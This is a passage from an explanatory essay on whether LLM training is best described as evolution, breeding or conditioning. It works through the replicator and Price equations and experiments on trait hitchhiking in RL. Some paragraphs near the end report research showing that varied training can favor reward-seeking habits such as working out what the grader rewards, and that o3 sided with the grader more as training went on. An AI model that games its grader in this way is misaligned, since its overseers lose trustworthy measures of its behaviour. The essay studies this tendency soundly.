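If many traits all mutate by similar amounts, the formula applies to each, and the population's average moves in the direction of the gradient. Evolution strategies estimate the gradient in much the same way. Buckman concludes that backpropagation is just a far more efficient way to calculate the update that selection would produce.

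The result depends on several assumptions:

- **Small, symmetric mutations.** Fitness has to be close to a straight line over the range of the mutations, and increases have to be as likely as decreases.
- **Equal variation.** If one trait's mutations have ten times the variance of another's, it moves ten times as far for the same slope, and the population no longer follows the plain gradient.
- **A fixed fitness function.** In nature, an animal's fitness depends on its rivals, predators and parasites, which are also evolving.
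- **A single cluster.** A real population can split into groups that evolve in different directions, as when one species becomes two. Ordinary training follows one set of weights.

Critics add that the random errors in gradient descent come from the choice of training examples, while those in evolution come from mutation and accidents of survival. They also say that the length of each step follows different rules. Supporters reply that widely used optimizers already change the length and direction of plain gradient steps, and nobody considers them a different kind of learning.

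The supporters have the stronger argument, but it also shows why "evolution" is a poor way to classify training methods. The derivation works for any smooth measure of fitness. Next-token loss is smooth in the weights, and so is the average reward, even if every individual reward is 0 or 1, because the model's probabilities change smoothly. Pretraining and reinforcement learning would therefore both count as evolution, and so would fitting a straight line to points by gradient descent.

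### Selective breeding

A further objection is that evolution influences behavior very indirectly. Selection changes genes, genes help build a brain, and the brain then learns from its own experience, so someone's taste for ice cream comes partly from having eaten it. Gradient descent directly changes the weights that produce behavior. RLHF is less direct because people's judgments are used to train a reward model, which is then used to train the policy, but it is still much more direct than evolution.

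Some writers prefer a comparison with selective breeding. Dog breeders chose the traits they wanted and controlled the conditions in which the animals lived, much as AI developers choose the training text, tasks and rewards. Breeders didn't try to produce dogs that would leave the most descendants in any environment, so it would be odd to judge a breed by that standard. Similarly, a model trained on particular tasks may learn habits that worked on those tasks without learning to pursue reward everywhere.

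Breeding is still much cruder than gradient descent, which adjusts every weight. A breeder has to wait for a useful variant to appear and can only accept or reject whole animals. The comparison with breeding also applies equally to black-box rewards and differentiable losses, because developers choose a pretraining dataset as deliberately as they choose a verifier. It describes who sets the objective but doesn't cover what the learner finds out from it.

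### Outputs as the population

The comparison with evolution becomes more informative if the population consists of the model's possible outputs instead of different versions of its weights. The outputs compete for probability, and the reward is their fitness. Biologists describe this kind of competition with the replicator equation:

rate of change of a variant's share = share × (its fitness − average fitness)

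*The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes that some policy-gradient methods take this form. *A finite-population bound on the selection limit* (Stillwell, 2026) describes the change in gene frequencies under a simple kind of selection as half a natural-gradient step on average fitness. A natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities rather than how far it moves the underlying parameters.

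An ordinary policy gradient behaves differently. In the four-token example, with a reward of 1 for "blue" and 0 for the rest, the initial rates of change are:

| Token | Probability | Replicator equation | Ordinary policy gradient on the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.1 | +0.09 | +0.011 |
| grey | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0 |
| red | 0.3 | −0.03 | −0.003 |
| loud | 0.4 | −0.04 | −0.008 |

Under the replicator equation, the three wrong tokens shrink at the same relative rate because they have the same fitness. Under the ordinary policy gradient, "loud" shrinks fastest and "grey" doesn't shrink at first. A rare correct token also spreads much more slowly under the policy gradient. If "blue" started with a probability of 0.001, its relative growth rate would be less than 0.002, compared with 0.999 under the replicator equation.

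Both processes need variation. Under the replicator equation, the average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the rewards, which is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 here. A closely related result in biology, Fisher's fundamental theorem, links the increase in a population's fitness to its genetic variance in fitness. Similarly, the bound that Razin and colleagues proved for policy gradients implies that training stalls when a model's answers all earn nearly the same reward.

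In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce the variants, and the reward can only favor some over others. Pretraining doesn't have this limitation, because the text supplies the right answer. The idea of variation followed by selection, when applied to outputs, therefore does distinguish the two main stages of training, since it fits reinforcement learning but not pretraining.

Some procedures select among models more literally. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes training loops that run many instances of a model, keep those whose actions earn rewards, and drop the rest. It also describes similar selection in deployment, where a customer may give the next job to the instance that completed the last one. When all the instances have identical weights, though, selecting among them can change later behavior only if they differ in something else that can be inherited, such as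 stored memories.

### Traits that spread without a reward of their own

In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. Within a few generations, the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears, curled tails and shorter, wider snouts. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning can spread unrewarded traits in a similar way.

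Suppose a model's answers can be correct or wrong and long or short, and the reward depends only on correctness. An update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.5 and that of every wrong answer by 0.67:

| Answer | Probability before | Ratio of new to old | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and long | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| Correct and short | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Wrong and long | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
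| Wrong and short | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

The proportion of long answers rises from 50% to 58%, even though the reward ignores length, because long answers were more often correct.

To describe such changes, Soubki and colleagues give each output a trait score. Here it is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. The trait level is the average score over the model's outputs. After an update, it equals the old average of ratio × score. The ratios themselves average 1, so the change in the trait level is the covariance between ratio and score, which is 0.583 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.083 in the example. If the scores can change as well, there is a second term:

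change in trait level = covariance of ratio and score + average of (ratio × change in score)

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. Its two terms are selection and transmission. The transmission term is zero for a property of the text, such as its length, because that property doesn't depend on which model wrote the text. The term can be nonzero for an internal feature, such as the strength of a pattern of activity inside the network, because an update can change the feature's value on the same text.

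#### How well the equation fits

Soubki and colleagues started with a simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. A hidden quality determined how often an action earned a reward. Some actions also had a trait that correlated with this quality but did not affect the reward. GRPO made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

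They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that included a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Between runs, they varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90%. After 100 updates, they tested each model on questions with wrong suggestions. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. Changing the suggestion had almost no effect on models trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no suggestions. The change calculated from the Price equation was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

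Following suggestions differs somewhat from a fox's floppy ears, however, because it is itself a way to get the reward. If suggestions are right 90% of the time, a model that always follows them earns the reward 90% of the time. The simulated trait is a clearer example of hitchhiking.

A third experiment tracked 15 internal features while Qwen3.5-2B-Base was trained on GSM8K. Only the layers after the measured layer were trained, which kept the transmission term at zero. The calculated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98.

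#### Accounting and prediction

That close fit is expected, because the Price equation is true by definition. The calculation uses the probabilities from both before and after the update, so only sampling error or a measurement mistake could cause a mismatch. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a method of accounting rather than forecasting, and *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* draws the same distinction.

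The Price equation also holds for any kind of training. In the earlier next-token example, one update changed the probabilities of "blue", "grey" and "red" from 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 to 0.17, 0.20 and 0.28. This raised the chance that the model would name a color from 60% to 65%, and the equation describes this rise just as it describes the spread of long answers.

A forecast needs an additional assumption about how training changes the probabilities. If each ratio equals 1 plus a constant times the answer's advantage, as in the replicator equation, then

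change in trait level = constant × covariance of reward and trait score

In the example with long answers, the covariance is 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1 and the constant is 0.83, which again gives 0.083. This version needs only information from before the update, but it can be wrong because all of a network's answers depend on the same weights. Rewarding one answer can also change the probability of another that received no reward.

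The experiment with internal features provides a partial test. Features that initially correlated positively with reward generally became stronger, and those that correlated negatively generally became weaker. But the changes leveled off after three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving. The initial correlation therefore predicted the direction of change but not its size or duration.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. The aim is to let developers change the cause instead of correcting the trait afterwards. The researchers tested the framework across several training pipelines. It predicts that more varied training, with the same compute, favors strategies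 that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

Training in varied environments could favor general habits over specialized ones. Suppose a habit grows 1% stronger with each update in which it helps. Each environment has a specialized habit that helps only there, while a general habit, such as working out what the grader rewards, helps everywhere but starts out 1,000 times weaker. After 1,000 updates in a single environment, both habits have grown by a factor of about 21,000, so the general one is still 1,000 times weaker. If the updates are instead spread evenly over ten environments, each specialized habit grows by a factor of only 2.7. The general habit still grows by a factor of about 21,000 and ends up about eight times as strong as each of them.

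*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a different toy model. In that model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse training has to be before it dominates, and the boundary is almost a straight line on a log-log plot. o3 sided with the grader more often as training went on, which fits this idea, but that experiment can't confirm it because it didn't vary task diversity.

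In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) suggests judging the language used for AI models by how much it helps people understand, predict and align them. By that standard, selection language is useful in reinforcement learning. It helps researchers identify quantities to measure before training, such as the correlation between a trait and the reward, and make a testable prediction about diversity. The word "evolution" adds little, because the predictions come from the equations and the assumptions about the update.

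### Conditioning as a counterexample

The claim that the feedback distinction sorts training methods better than the older names is harder to defend for "conditioning". Strictly, operant conditioning requires an action by the learner and a consequence that follows it. Reinforcement learning with a verifier has both, while pretraining has neither because the model generates no text. The strict definition therefore separates the two main stages of training just as the feedback distinction does, without referring to derivatives.

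The name "conditioning" is also useful in practice because it points to techniques from animal training. A trainer can't reward a behavior that never occurs, so animal trainers use "shaping", rewarding closer and closer approximations to the behavior they want. Clay and colleagues did something similar when they rewarded intermediate results on a competition problem that their model rarely solved.

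*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested how far training depends on successes the model has produced. In its games, an agent could use a familiar key or switch to a hammer. The key usually worked, so the agent had used it in most of the rewarded games. With every training objective and group size tested, decisions in which habit and evidence conflicted still moved towards the better choice. A simple account of conditioning might predict that the agent would use the key more and more, whether or not it was the better choice.

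Training still needed enough examples of the hammer succeeding. When the agent switched in 1 of 23 decisions in the pretraining data, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch. When switching was rarer, reinforcement learning strengthened the original habit and made the agent worse than before.

However, how often the agent tried the hammer in a given decision barely predicted whether that decision improved. In one run, it never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules, but its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Psychologists have long known about generalization, in which an animal trained to respond to one tone also responds to similar tones. But the strict definition of conditioning and the kind of feedback don't predict how far learning will spread.

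#### What the name adds

"Conditioning" also suggests things that training lacks. A rat tastes the food, becomes less hungry and can change its behavior within the same session. A language model's reward usually exists only in the training software, which uses it to update the model after the model has finished writing. The update doesn't require the model to experience the reward, or even to detect it. Skinner's definition didn't require pleasure either, since he identified a reinforcer by its effect on behavior. But in everyday use, "reward" implies something the learner enjoys and wants, which can make it seem obvious that a model trained on rewards will want them.

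The two processes can also differ when rewards stop. A rat that no longer gets food gradually stops pressing the lever, which psychologists call extinction. Suppose a model gives the same answer almost every time and the verifier starts returning 0 for everything. In GRPO, every advantage is then zero, so the habit persists unless a drift penalty changes it. In PPO, a critic that still predicts a reward of 1 produces an advantage of −1, which makes the answer less likely until the critic's prediction falls to 0. Whether anything like extinction occurs therefore depends on the baseline, which readers can't infer from the word "conditioning".

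### How the names handle borderline methods

The names and the feedback distinction differ most on methods that combine features of pretraining and reinforcement learning:

| Method | Strict evolution: scores changed copies of the model | Strict conditioning: the learner's own act has a consequence | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining with backpropagation | No | No | Instructive, uses the derivative |
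| Evolution strategies on next-token loss | Yes | No | Instructive text, uses only the loss value |
| Evolution strategies with a verifier | Yes | Only for copies that training discards | Evaluative, uses only the value |
| GRPO with a verifier | No | Yes | Evaluative, uses only the value |
| Reward gradients in image models | No | Yes | Evaluative, uses the derivative |
| DPO on another model's answers | No | No | Evaluative, uses only the verdict |

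In its loose sense, "evolution" covers every row. It separates slow changes to the weights from what a model picks up in its prompt, as Buckman intended, but it doesn't distinguish one training method from another. In its strict sense, the word correctly identifies evolution strategies, whatever they are trained on. It then groups learning from text with learning from a verifier, because it describes how training searches for better weights, not what the feedback contains.

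"Conditioning", taken strictly, is a good name for policy-gradient training on a model's own outputs. But it also covers training image models with reward gradients, which provide information about how to change the output as well as how good it was, whereas a food pellet gives a rat no information about how to change its behavior. The strict sense also excludes DPO on another model's answers, even though that feedback consists entirely of judgments about which answer is better.

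The feedback distinction handles these cases better, but only if it separates whether the feedback gives the right answer or a judgment from whether training uses a derivative or only a value. A single division into differentiable and black-box feedback would group evolution strategies on text with GRPO and separate image models trained on rewards from other models trained on rewards. The feedback distinction is much better than "evolution", which either covers everything or describes only the search method. Its advantage over "conditioning" is much smaller and comes entirely from the borderline methods.
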